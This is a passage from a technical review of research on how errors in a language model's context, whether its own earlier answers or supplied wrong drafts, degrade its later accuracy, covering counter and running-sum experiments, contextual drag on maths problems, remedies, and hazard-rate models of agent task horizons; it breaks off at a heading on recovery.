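*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) found that a model could keep one kind of running value without errors. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with its reasoning mode off. For each record, it wrote how many records it had processed so far, copied a code, added two numbers and copied a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stayed in its history.

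The counter was never wrong in 20 runs on each of two machines, a total of 8,000 steps per machine. The other parts of the task produced errors. Mistakes in recognising duplicates became about six times as common after step 200, partly because the model had to remember codes from further back and partly because it began to report new codes as old ones.

Sinha and colleagues had also tested Qwen3-8B, which could not keep a running sum for long. Serval thinks this is consistent with the counter result, because each turn of the sum requires a lookup and an addition with numbers of up to two digits, while the counter only goes up by one. A model can continue 41, 42, 43 as a pattern without doing arithmetic. Self-conditioning also could not start with the counter, because the history never contained a wrong count.

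In a further experiment, Serval planted an error at around step 100 by changing the count in one of the model's past answers to ten more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model carried the error forward but made no new ones. By the measures used in the running-sum experiment, its turn accuracy is perfect, because each new count is one more than the last, but its task accuracy is zero from the planted error onwards. Serval planted only one error, so his result does not show how well the model would count after dozens of separate mistakes.

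When each later message began with the last valid count, all 20 runs returned to the true number within two steps. The model evidently used whatever count was in front of it and kept no separate tally that would have exposed the false one.

Text that had nothing to do with the count could also break the counter. Serval placed various blocks of text before each record, with these results:

| Text before each record | Steps | Runs with a counter error |
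|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 of 20 |
| The task's rules | 400 | 6 of 8 |
| A list of the codes already seen | 400 | 20 of 20 |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 400 | 20 of 20 |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 200 | 15 of 20 |
| The same, followed by neutral filler | 200 | 19 of 20 |
| The same, followed by the correct count | 200 | 0 of 20 |

A memory system might add something like the list of seen codes to help an agent, and the list did reduce duplicate errors. On one machine, the model made less than a quarter as many with the list as without it. But the list also made the counter fail in every run, usually within about the first 20 steps. The model's copying and addition changed much less. A developer who measured only duplicates would conclude that the extra memory had improved the agent.

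The neutral filler was as long as the reminder with the correct count, so the reminder did not work just by adding text. It may have worked partly because its wording identified the count as the last valid one. Repetition also seems to have mattered. When Serval gave the reminder only once, after the first counter error, 8 of the 15 affected runs stayed correct for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. In 5 of the 15, the model continued from its own wrong number despite the reminder. The test software supplied the correct count, and an agent in real use would need another reliable source.

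Serval also checked whether earlier errors might explain the rise in duplicate mistakes. He counted only steps at which the model had made no previous error of any kind. On one machine, the error rate still rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% afterwards, and the other machine showed nearly the same increase. The result is tentative because each machine had only five late errors, but it suggests that a model can get worse late in a task even when it has no mistakes of its own to read.

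### Other tests of a model's own history

Each of the following studies changes how much of its own past a model sees, though none repeats the running-sum intervention. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on 100-turn conversations about changing quantities, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Şenol adjusted the difficulty to each model and kept it from rising during the conversation. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

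That benefit is large but does not measure self-conditioning. The summary is shorter than the history, leaves out the model's earlier answers and supplies the right values, and any of these could help. Şenol also scored answers against the true state, so one inherited error could make a long series of answers wrong. He therefore describes the comparison as a test of a remedy and draws no conclusion about the cause.

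His other experiment used 48 mathematics problems, which the user revealed one piece at a time. The models saw the same user messages either with or without their own earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems without its replies and 69% with them, while Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but the small difference could have been due to chance.

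When Mistral failed, it tended to say that it needed more information even though it had the whole problem. That had usually been the right reply until the last piece of the problem arrived, and the model tended to repeat it when its earlier replies were in its history. Answers that were correct at the time can therefore lead a model to answer wrongly later.

Experiments with small code models better test whether length alone causes the harm. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares showing a model its own failed program with simply asking it to try again from the original problem. Seeing the failure lowered the success rate by 6.1 percentage points. Adding a similar amount of code from two solved problems did no harm, so the extra text was not the cause. But unlike the solved examples, the failed program was for the same problem, so the model may have been stuck on one approach rather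 than more prone to error in general. The harm appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. In the running-sum experiment, greater size gave no protection, but the tasks are too different to show why the results differ.

Models can sometimes complete long chains of exact steps without error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a fixed-length code. The computation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. A single wrong digit would spoil the result. On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a final code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs there ended without a code, some because the model looped or stopped early and others because the researchers had abandoned them during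 development.

In this version of the test, the tools did all the arithmetic, and the model mainly had to copy numbers and put them in the right order. Like Serval's counter, the task made each step easy enough that many runs contained no errors. When a run did go wrong, Pai and Xian put the first wrong number into a correct copy of the procedure to see what code that error alone would produce. This let them separate new mistakes from the consequences of an old one, much as turn accuracy does. Giving the calculations to a tool may protect an agent more reliably than asking it to check its own sums, because it keeps some errors out of the history.

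Pakhomov and colleagues point out a limitation of all the running-sum evidence. The running total exists only in the conversation, so replacing an earlier answer changes both the record and the state it describes. The experiment therefore cannot show whether correcting an agent's transcript would help while its database still holds the error.

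## Whether reasoning models are still affected

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, showed no self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment. Sinha and colleagues summarize the result as "Thinking fixes self-conditioning". But when other researchers gave reasoning models failed solutions to hard problems, many did far worse than they had without those solutions, including the Qwen3 family, which had seemed immune. A developer therefore can't count on avoiding the problem by choosing a reasoning model.

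### Steady at turn 100

The evidence that reasoning models are unaffected by rereading their own mistakes comes from the Qwen3 models with thinking mode on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whether none, some or all of their earlier answers were wrong.

Asking an ordinary model to reason in writing did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy. Sinha and colleagues told the Gemma3 models to think step by step, but the test was hard to set up. When they removed the reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning and copied the bare answers in their history. When they kept the reasoning and changed only the final answers, the reasoning contradicted the answers. They then used a program to write flawed reasoning that matched each wrong answer, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. They consider this result tentative because a chain of reasoning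 can go wrong in many places, and they could not control for all of them.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the Qwen3 result. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most natural way. Researchers proposed a similar remedy for exposure bias in 2015. The second is that the software deletes a reasoning model's old chains of thought and keeps only its answers, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers.

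Which explanation is right matters for agents, because protection from training would carry over to any task, while protection from deleting old reasoning would depend on the harness. OpenAI's Codex, for example, keeps the reasoning from before earlier tool calls in its prompt. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the Qwen3 models had both the training and the deletion. Repeating it with the old reasoning left in place would help distinguish them.

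It is also unclear how the models reached their answers. A model can find the new total by adding one number to its last answer, or by adding up all 100 numbers from the start. The second method would explain why the reasoning never mentions earlier answers. But a model that returned to the true total after a wrong answer would score lower on turn accuracy. The steady scores suggest that the models did use their last answer, unless the researchers scored this test differently. With either method, the model does not need the 98 answers before the last one.

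Reasoning also prevents many first mistakes, which leaves an agent with fewer errors to reread. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models without written reasoning managed six at most. But these tests began with an empty history, so they do not show how the four models would respond to a history containing mistakes.

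### Failed solutions to hard problems

Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in their study of contextual drag, the tendency of a failed attempt to make new attempts resemble it. All 11 of their models were reasoning models. Three were proprietary (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro), and the other eight were open-weight, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on.

The researchers first had the open-weight models attempt each set of problems with nothing else in the context. They took the failed solutions, or drafts, from the three best models on each set, and kept only problems on which these three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model then attempted every remaining problem 16 times without a draft and 16 times with one or two wrong drafts.

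When given a draft, the model was instructed to check it step by step, stop at the first fatal error and give a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the draft was wrong, the model had to write its own complete solution, but it could reuse sound ideas from the draft. The drafts contained only the written-up solutions, with the chains of thought removed.

On the AIME 2024 problems, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one correct answer. Each model made 160 attempts in each condition.

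GPT-5's scores were less steady on other competitions. With one wrong draft, its score fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on AIME 2025 and from 91.1% to 84.8% on the 2025 HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, but rose by about one point on the 2024 HMMT. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.8% on AIME 2024 with or without one wrong draft. The paper lists the same three scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on AIME 2025, which may be a copying error, so small differences in the Gemini results deserve some caution. Because of the cost, the researchers tested the proprietary models only on competition mathematics.

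The Qwen3 results conflict most directly with the idea that thinking removes the effect. Models in this family were unaffected by 99 wrong totals but lost much of their accuracy when given one failed proof or calculation. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B fell from 65.0% to 41.3% with one wrong draft and to 30.0% with two. Qwen3-8B fell from 55.6% to 30.6% and then to 20.6%.

These losses apply to problems that good models sometimes get wrong, so they would probably be smaller over a whole exam. Wrong drafts occasionally helped. Qwen3-8B improved from 21.9% to 27.0% on HMMT 2024 when it was given two. Those drafts came from stronger models, so they may have contained useful steps as well as a wrong answer.

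### Labels and verdicts

A wrong draft might do harm only because the model doesn't notice the mistake. To test this, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to say repeatedly that the draft was wrong and to warn against copying its answer. In a separate test, they removed the instruction to check the draft. The table shows the accuracy of six models on AIME 2024 problems. The two Nemotron models are reasoning models from Nvidia.

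| Model | No draft | One wrong draft, with instruction to check | Same, with the draft labelled incorrect | One wrong draft, no instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 30.6% | 41.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 43.8% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% | 56.3% |
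| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 66.9% |

Labeling the draft "incorrect" never brought a model back to the score it had without a draft. The label recovered roughly half of the loss in the Nemotron models and somewhat less in the Qwen3 models. GPT-OSS-20B did not benefit, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with the label than without it, as it also did on the other three mathematics sets.

Without the instruction to check the draft (last column), GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3%, so the wrong draft lowered its score by about 11 percentage points instead of 34. Most of the larger drop therefore came from having to examine a wrong solution before solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues note that checking makes responses longer, which can itself hurt performance. The Qwen3 models' scores fell almost as much without the instruction as with it, and on a set of graduate-level science questions,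 Qwen3-32B scored higher with the instruction (34.2%) than without it (22.7%).

Labels helped most on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen3-32B scored 70.6% with no draft, 40.5% with a wrong one and 80.5% when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The format may matter too, because the label rules out one of the four options. But the science questions also have four options, and Qwen3-32B scored 54.9% on them with a labelled wrong draft, slightly below its 57.6% with no draft. Ruling out an option evidently does not always make up for the effect of reading the bad argument for it.

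The researchers also looked separately at responses in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B answered correctly in 93.3% of these, compared with 83.8% without a draft, so the main danger for this model seems to be accepting the draft. Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 49.0%, well below its usual 65.0%, and GPT-OSS-20B in only 28.5%.

Selecting only attempts in which a model finds the mistake favours the models, because they probably understand the problem fairly well in those attempts. Even in these attempts, GPT-OSS-20B scored 23 percentage points lower than it did without a draft. Some models are therefore influenced by an error even when they spot it.

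### What carries over from a rejected draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether solutions written after a draft resembled it. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each number once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Every solution can be drawn as a tree whose nodes are the numbers, at the tips, and the operations, where the branches meet. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one into the other.

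Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the draft answer is (8 × 6) ÷ (4 + 2), which equals 8. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2), and this one change makes the result 24. The solution 2 × 6 + 8 + 4 also equals 24 but has a different structure, so reaching it from the draft takes more changes.

The researchers found that solutions a model wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions the same model wrote without it. The difference remained when they removed the prompt's advice to reuse sound ideas, which they had suspected was the only cause. It also remained when the context held two drafts and they measured the distance to the nearer one.

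As the example shows, staying close to a failed attempt is sometimes the quickest way to succeed. A wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the game from 78.3% to 41.6%, and labelling the draft as incorrect brought accuracy back up to 74.4%. New solutions still tended to resemble the labelled drafts, so a draft can keep influencing what a model writes after most of its effect on accuracy is gone.

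### Rereading its own answers

In most of these tests, the failed draft came from another model. Three models supplied the drafts. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 were not among them, and any of the three that were tested also received drafts from the other two. The results are relevant to agents that pass work to one another, but they do not directly measure how an agent's own errors affect it.

Cheng and colleagues ran one test in which GPT-OSS-20B read its own work. The model solved a problem, received its solution as a draft, wrote a new one and repeated the process. Averaged over 16 such sequences, accuracy gradually declined. Majority voting over independent attempts, by contrast, steadily raised accuracy.

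When a model revises its work repeatedly, each attempt begins with the last one, so a mistake can carry over from one version to the next. Many agents revise plans or programs this way. The drafts in this test could also be correct, so the decline means that the model lost more right answers than it gained. However, the model tested had the worst contextual drag on mathematics, and GPT-5 might well have held steady.

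Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers as a model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. The model's answers then narrowed, an effect they call pigeonholing. The three large models they tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe only Gemini as thinking before it answered, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so most of their evidence concerns models that answered directly.

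On 43 problems about the geometry of shapes, accuracy fell by 37% on average when wrong answers appeared as the model's earlier replies, and by 39% when the user suggested one. In the coding test, the user's errors did more harm than errors in the model's earlier replies. That test gave each model only problems it had already failed once, so its scores cannot be used to rank the models. For mathematics and code, the planted mistake was usually the one the model made most often, which makes the test closer to real self-conditioning than random errors would.

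Nam and colleagues found that repeating a wrong answer more times in the history lowered accuracy further. They tested three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 4B, on six multiple-choice tests. Averaged over the tests, accuracy fell by between 10% and 42% after one wrong reply and by between 24% and 62% after five. All three models were instruction-following versions without extended reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures how quickly the effect grows in reasoning models. The wrong answer was also the same each time, whereas in the running sum the wrong totals varied and the model had a new number to add at every turn.

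Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on open questions show that a model's earlier replies can still influence it when it reasons. The model answered real users' questions 50 times each. With no history, it gave an average of 49 different replies per question. After one of its own replies had appeared five times in the conversation, it gave only 8. GPT-4.1, which did not use extended reasoning, went from 48 to 46. These counts treat any change of wording as a different reply, and repeating a good reply is not a mistake.

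### Why the results differ

The three studies placed errors in different positions and asked the models to do different things with them.

| | Running sum | Failed drafts | Pigeonholing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the error | The model's earlier answers | A draft in the user's message | The model's earlier replies, or the user's suggestion |
| Origin of the error | A program | Usually another model | Often the model's most common mistake; random in multiple-choice tests |
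| Question it concerns | Earlier turns | The question at hand | The question at hand |
| The model's task | Add the next number | Check the draft, then solve the problem | Answer the question again |
| Reasoning models tested | Qwen3 | All 11 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The Qwen3 results most likely conflict because a model can ignore its old totals but not a draft it has to work from. A wrong total from turn 40 is irrelevant to the addition at turn 100. A draft, however, contains a complete method for the problem the model is trying to solve, and the model is prompted to go through it. Difficulty probably matters too. Nearly every model could do a single step of the running sum, while Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models often failed, where a persuasive wrong argument is more likely to mislead.

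An agent may reread its mistakes while doing a new task or while revising the work that contains them. When a bookkeeping agent moves on to a new invoice, its old mistakes are about other invoices, and a reasoning model may be able to disregard them. But if a supplier disputes the balance, the agent has to recheck its calculation, and the old mistake is then part of the work it is revising.

The running-sum result shows that reasoning models from one family can ignore irrelevant errors in an easy task, but not why they can or whether models from other companies would do the same.

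The drafts experiment weakens the case that either proposed explanation holds generally. Cheng and colleagues also removed the chains of thought from the drafts, and the Qwen3 models still lost accuracy, so deleting old reasoning is not enough when the remaining answer is a full argument. Reinforcement learning may not be enough either. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B further training that rewarded only correct final answers, and its scores with a wrong draft rose by just 2 to 5 percentage points on the four mathematics sets. Longer or different training might achieve more.

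The experiment has no condition with irrelevant text as long as a draft. But correct drafts raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.9% to 73.1%, so the extra text and the request to check it do no harm in themselves, and the effect depends on what the draft says.

It is harder to tell whether a wrong draft causes new mistakes, because a model that copies the draft's final answer has only repeated the old one. The running-sum experiment scores repeated and new mistakes separately, but the drafts experiment does not. Responses in which the model had rejected the draft come closest to showing new mistakes, and the harm in those responses varied greatly between models. Neither study shows what happens when a reasoning model rereads a long record of its own genuine errors, including its old reasoning, during a task that requires it to use that record.

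The newest models in these studies are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released before mid-2026. Wrong drafts had only a small effect on GPT-5 and the Gemini models, which suggests that stronger models resist such drafts better, but the problems were also easier for those models.

### Cleaning up a draft before using it

Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies, which they call context denoising, that have the model improve the draft before it solves the problem. In the first, the model corrects the draft, then solves the problem with the corrected version in its context. In the second, it writes a general plan without seeing the draft, keeps only the draft's steps that seem correct and fit the plan, then solves the problem with the remaining steps.

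Filtering was usually more reliable than correction. On the science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 22.7% with an untreated draft, 27.0% with a corrected one and 58.4% with a filtered one, compared with 57.6% with no draft. Cheng and colleagues think correction helps less because the draft is already influencing the model when it makes corrections, while the plan used for filtering is made without that influence. But on HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B did better with correction (62.2%) than with filtering (45.8%). On the general-knowledge test, Qwen3-32B scored 39.1% with filtering, compared with 70.6% with no draft.

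Each method needs at least twice as much computation as answering directly. If the developer already knows that a draft is wrong, deleting it and letting the model start again takes less computation. Filtering is worthwhile if it does better than a fresh start. On HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with filtering and 80.4% with a fresh start. Part of that gain may come from the extra planning step, which the researchers did not test without a draft.

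### Training a model to start again

Another remedy is to train the model to abandon a bad draft. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B this way using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. They built 40,000 examples with an incorrect draft. Each joined the model's own correct rejection of the draft with a successful solution it had written with no draft in its context. In another 40,000 examples, the draft was correct, and the model approved it and reused its answer.

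The table shows accuracy before and after this training. The last column, calculated from those scores, is the share of drafts that must be wrong for the training to break even. If training raises accuracy by *g* percentage points when the draft is wrong and lowers accuracy by *l* points when it is right, average accuracy improves only when the share of wrong drafts is above *l* / (*l* + *g*).

| Problems | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before → after | Correct draft, before → after | Share of wrong drafts needed to benefit |
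|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% | 93% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% | 81% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% | 81% |

Training improved the model's scores with wrong drafts on every set, but the gain was large only on AIME 2024. With correct drafts, its scores fell by more than 20 percentage points on every set, to roughly the level it had originally reached without any draft. It was as if the model had learned to rely less on drafts in general, even though half of its training examples taught it to reuse good ones. An agent whose notes are mostly right would do worse after this training.

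Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models on multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained synthetic mistakes, rewarding the models for answering correctly despite the mistakes. For comparison, they trained the same models on questions without planted mistakes. They ran this comparison once with school science questions and once with questions about what people in short stories think and want. They then tested the models on both subjects and on four other tests.

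After three wrong replies in the history, models trained with errors scored 56% on average, and models trained without them scored 41%. Nam and colleagues report a relative improvement of 43%, but their printed averages give 38%. When the error came from the user, the scores were 52% and 33%, which matches the 60% relative improvement they report. The absolute gains were about 15 and 20 percentage points.

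Results varied widely between models. On graduate-level science questions, after three wrong replies, Gemma 2 2B scored 4% with ordinary training and 34% after training with errors. Qwen3 4B gained nothing on average on the science and knowledge tests. It stayed at about 18% on the graduate-level questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, but improved by about 18 percentage points on questions about people.

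Ordinary reinforcement learning could make the problem worse. Qwen2.5 3B answered 72% of the school science questions correctly when the user suggested a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell to 14% after training without planted errors, but rose to 92% when the training included them. Rewarding correct answers does not by itself teach a model to resist bad suggestions if the training contains none.

Nam and colleagues also let the trained models make several attempts at a problem in a live conversation, where the errors in the history were the models' own. The training did not always help in this setting. They explain that it helps a model keep its existing ability to solve a problem when someone adds a wrong answer to its context. A model that has just failed a problem on its own may lack that ability, and its context also contains the failed attempt. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty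 when they trained models on artificial errors.

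## How errors add up, and how often agents recover

Training can make a model less sensitive to mistakes in its context. How much that helps depends on whether the task fails at the first error or leaves the agent time to correct it.

### The horizon formula

With constant step accuracy *p* and no recovery from errors, an agent completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. From this, Sinha and colleagues derive the horizon length *H*, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*<sup>*H*</sup> = *s* and taking logarithms gives:

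*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that the length of tasks agents can complete can grow exponentially even while progress on short tests slows.

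The formula also shows that self-conditioning cannot affect horizon length, because the effect needs an error in the context, and by then the run has already failed. A model that is highly sensitive to its own mistakes will therefore have the same horizon length as one that ignores them, if the two are equally accurate with a clean history. In the running-sum experiment, the best model made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, and self-conditioning can't explain that result. The only exception would be the effect of mistakes that the score doesn't count, such as a wrong remark in a model's reasoning that never reaches its answer.

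Self-conditioning matters when a run can still produce useful work after an error. If an agent processes 200 invoices and each one counts separately, a mistake on the third does little harm by itself, but it does much more if it makes the agent more likely to make errors on the other 197.

### When errors raise the error rate

A toy model shows how large this extra cost could be. The numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of an error at the next step is

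*a* + *b* × (share of past steps that were wrong)

Here the agent's error rate is *a* with a clean history, and it rises by *b* times the share of past steps that were wrong. In the long run, that share settles at the error rate, *x*. So *x* = *a* + *bx*, which gives *x* = *a*/(1 − *b*) as long as *b* is below 1. With *a* = 2%, the long-run error rate is 4% at *b* = 0.5 and 20% at *b* = 0.9.

The agent's share of wrong steps may take a long time to reach its long-run level. After *n* steps, the next step multiplies the expected gap between the two by (*n* + *b*)/(*n* + 1). Multiplying these factors from the first step onward shows that the expected gap shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>*b*−1</sup>.

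| Sensitivity *b* | Long-run error rate | Average share wrong after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Early excess of errors left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 66% |

With strong feedback, a test of 100 steps would greatly understate how bad the agent eventually becomes. Early luck would also matter, because two runs that began differently would still have very different shares of wrong steps at step 100. But the model exaggerates the importance of the first step. If that step is wrong, the share of wrong steps so far is 100%, so at *b* = 0.9 the next step has a 92% chance of being wrong.

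In this model, if the harness corrects half of all wrong entries in the history, the long-run error rate at *b* = 0.9 falls from 20% to 3.6%. This assumes that the agent responds only to the errors that remain, which makes the feedback half as strong.

When the agent sees only its five most recent steps, an early burst of errors fades much faster than with the full history, halving about every 20 steps at *b* = 0.9. But the long-run error rate is still 20%, because the share of wrong steps within the window settles at the same level as in the full history. An agent that starts with no errors also reaches that rate sooner than it would with the full history.

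Showing an agent fewer of its past steps lowers its long-run error rate only if the agent responds to the number of errors it sees, and not just to the share of those steps that are wrong. Suppose each visible error adds five percentage points to a base error rate of 2%. The long-run rate is then 2.7% if the agent sees its last 5 steps, 4% if it sees 10 and 20% if it sees 18. If it sees 20 or more, errors build up until every step is wrong.

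The number of wrong replies seems to matter. In Nam and colleagues' tests, five did more harm than one, even though the share of wrong replies was 100% in both cases. The benefit of a sliding window in the running-sum experiment also suggests this.

### Half-lives and hazard rates

Researchers have looked for signs of a changing error rate in results from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

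Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The probability of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the agent's half-life would be its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success.

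This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that a task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

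Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, the shape *k*, which allows the hazard to change. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. What persuaded Ord was that every AI model's estimate was significantly below 1. The formula gives these success rates:

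| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

METR's curve compares different tasks and does not follow an agent through a single one, so its falling hazard does not rule out self-conditioning. An agent that makes more mistakes as it goes along should still become more likely to fail within a task.

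Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half a 10% chance. Across one-minute tasks, the average failure rate is 5.5%. At 30 minutes, nearly all the successes come from the easier kind, so making the tasks a minute longer reduces the number of successes by only about 1.5%. The failure rate per minute appears to fall by almost three-quarters, although it is constant within every task. Ord warned of this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

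*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that little can be inferred from the curve, assuming that tasks differ in difficulty and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. A fitted shape of 0.6 could then come from tasks whose true shape is 0.6 or any higher number, including shapes above 1, where the hazard rises. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but varying difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

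His solution is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a 30-minute task will both succeed as often as one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task. If the hazard rises during a run, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed, because neither reaches the riskier second half hour. In general, the chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2<sup>1/*k*</sup>*t* succeeds. At *k* = 2, two 30-minute runs are equivalent to one run of about 42 minutes.

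Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, every interval based on runs from different batches indicated a rising hazard. Comparing different batches is important because runs launched together may share a technical fault, and the resulting agreement would look like a rising hazard. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

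These results remove one apparent objection to self-conditioning but do not show that it happens. Zhao's method assumes that a long task is the same process as a short one, run for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. He also points out that the result could arise if human working time only loosely tracks difficulty. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* takes the related view that a task's length is a rating of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. Even if the hazard does rise, the cause might be longer contexts rather than earlier errors.

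In a more direct test, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were given tasks that had been combined or extended in a controlled way. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As subtasks were added, the success rate at first held steady or declined gradually, then dropped abruptly. If every subtask had the same chance of failure, each added subtask would reduce the success rate by the same fraction, and there would be no sudden drop.

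The added subtasks may have been harder, however, and combining tasks also requires the agent to switch between them and check that work on one has not disturbed another. Wang, Bai and colleagues list "history error accumulation" as one of seven types of failure. Their examples include an agent that keeps repeating a failed click and a database query that omits a filter, which affects every later result. Only the first could be self-conditioning, since the second is a single error that later steps inherit.

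### Errors that come in bursts

If errors are independent, they should be scattered randomly through a run. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, tested this. At each step, they compared the state implied by the agent's history with the state recorded by the test environment. They call an unbroken stretch of steps with a large discrepancy an avalanche.

In a simulated shop where agents handle customer requests, the agents' errors were more tightly clustered and came in larger bursts than artificial errors generated independently at the same average rate. A two-state Markov model, in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous step was wrong, reproduced more of this pattern than the independent errors did.

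Such clustering can occur without any new mistakes. Song and Cai measure whether the agent's picture of the world is wrong, not whether each update to that picture is wrong, so one uncorrected error can produce a long avalanche.

The length of the task and the ability of the model limited the size of an avalanche, which is the discrepancy added up over all its steps. On a puzzle task, the largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the researchers allowed longer runs. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, agents left incorrect states with probability 0.97, but they also left successful states with probability 0.82, so they tended to change state in general and were not especially good at fixing mistakes.

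### How often agents recover

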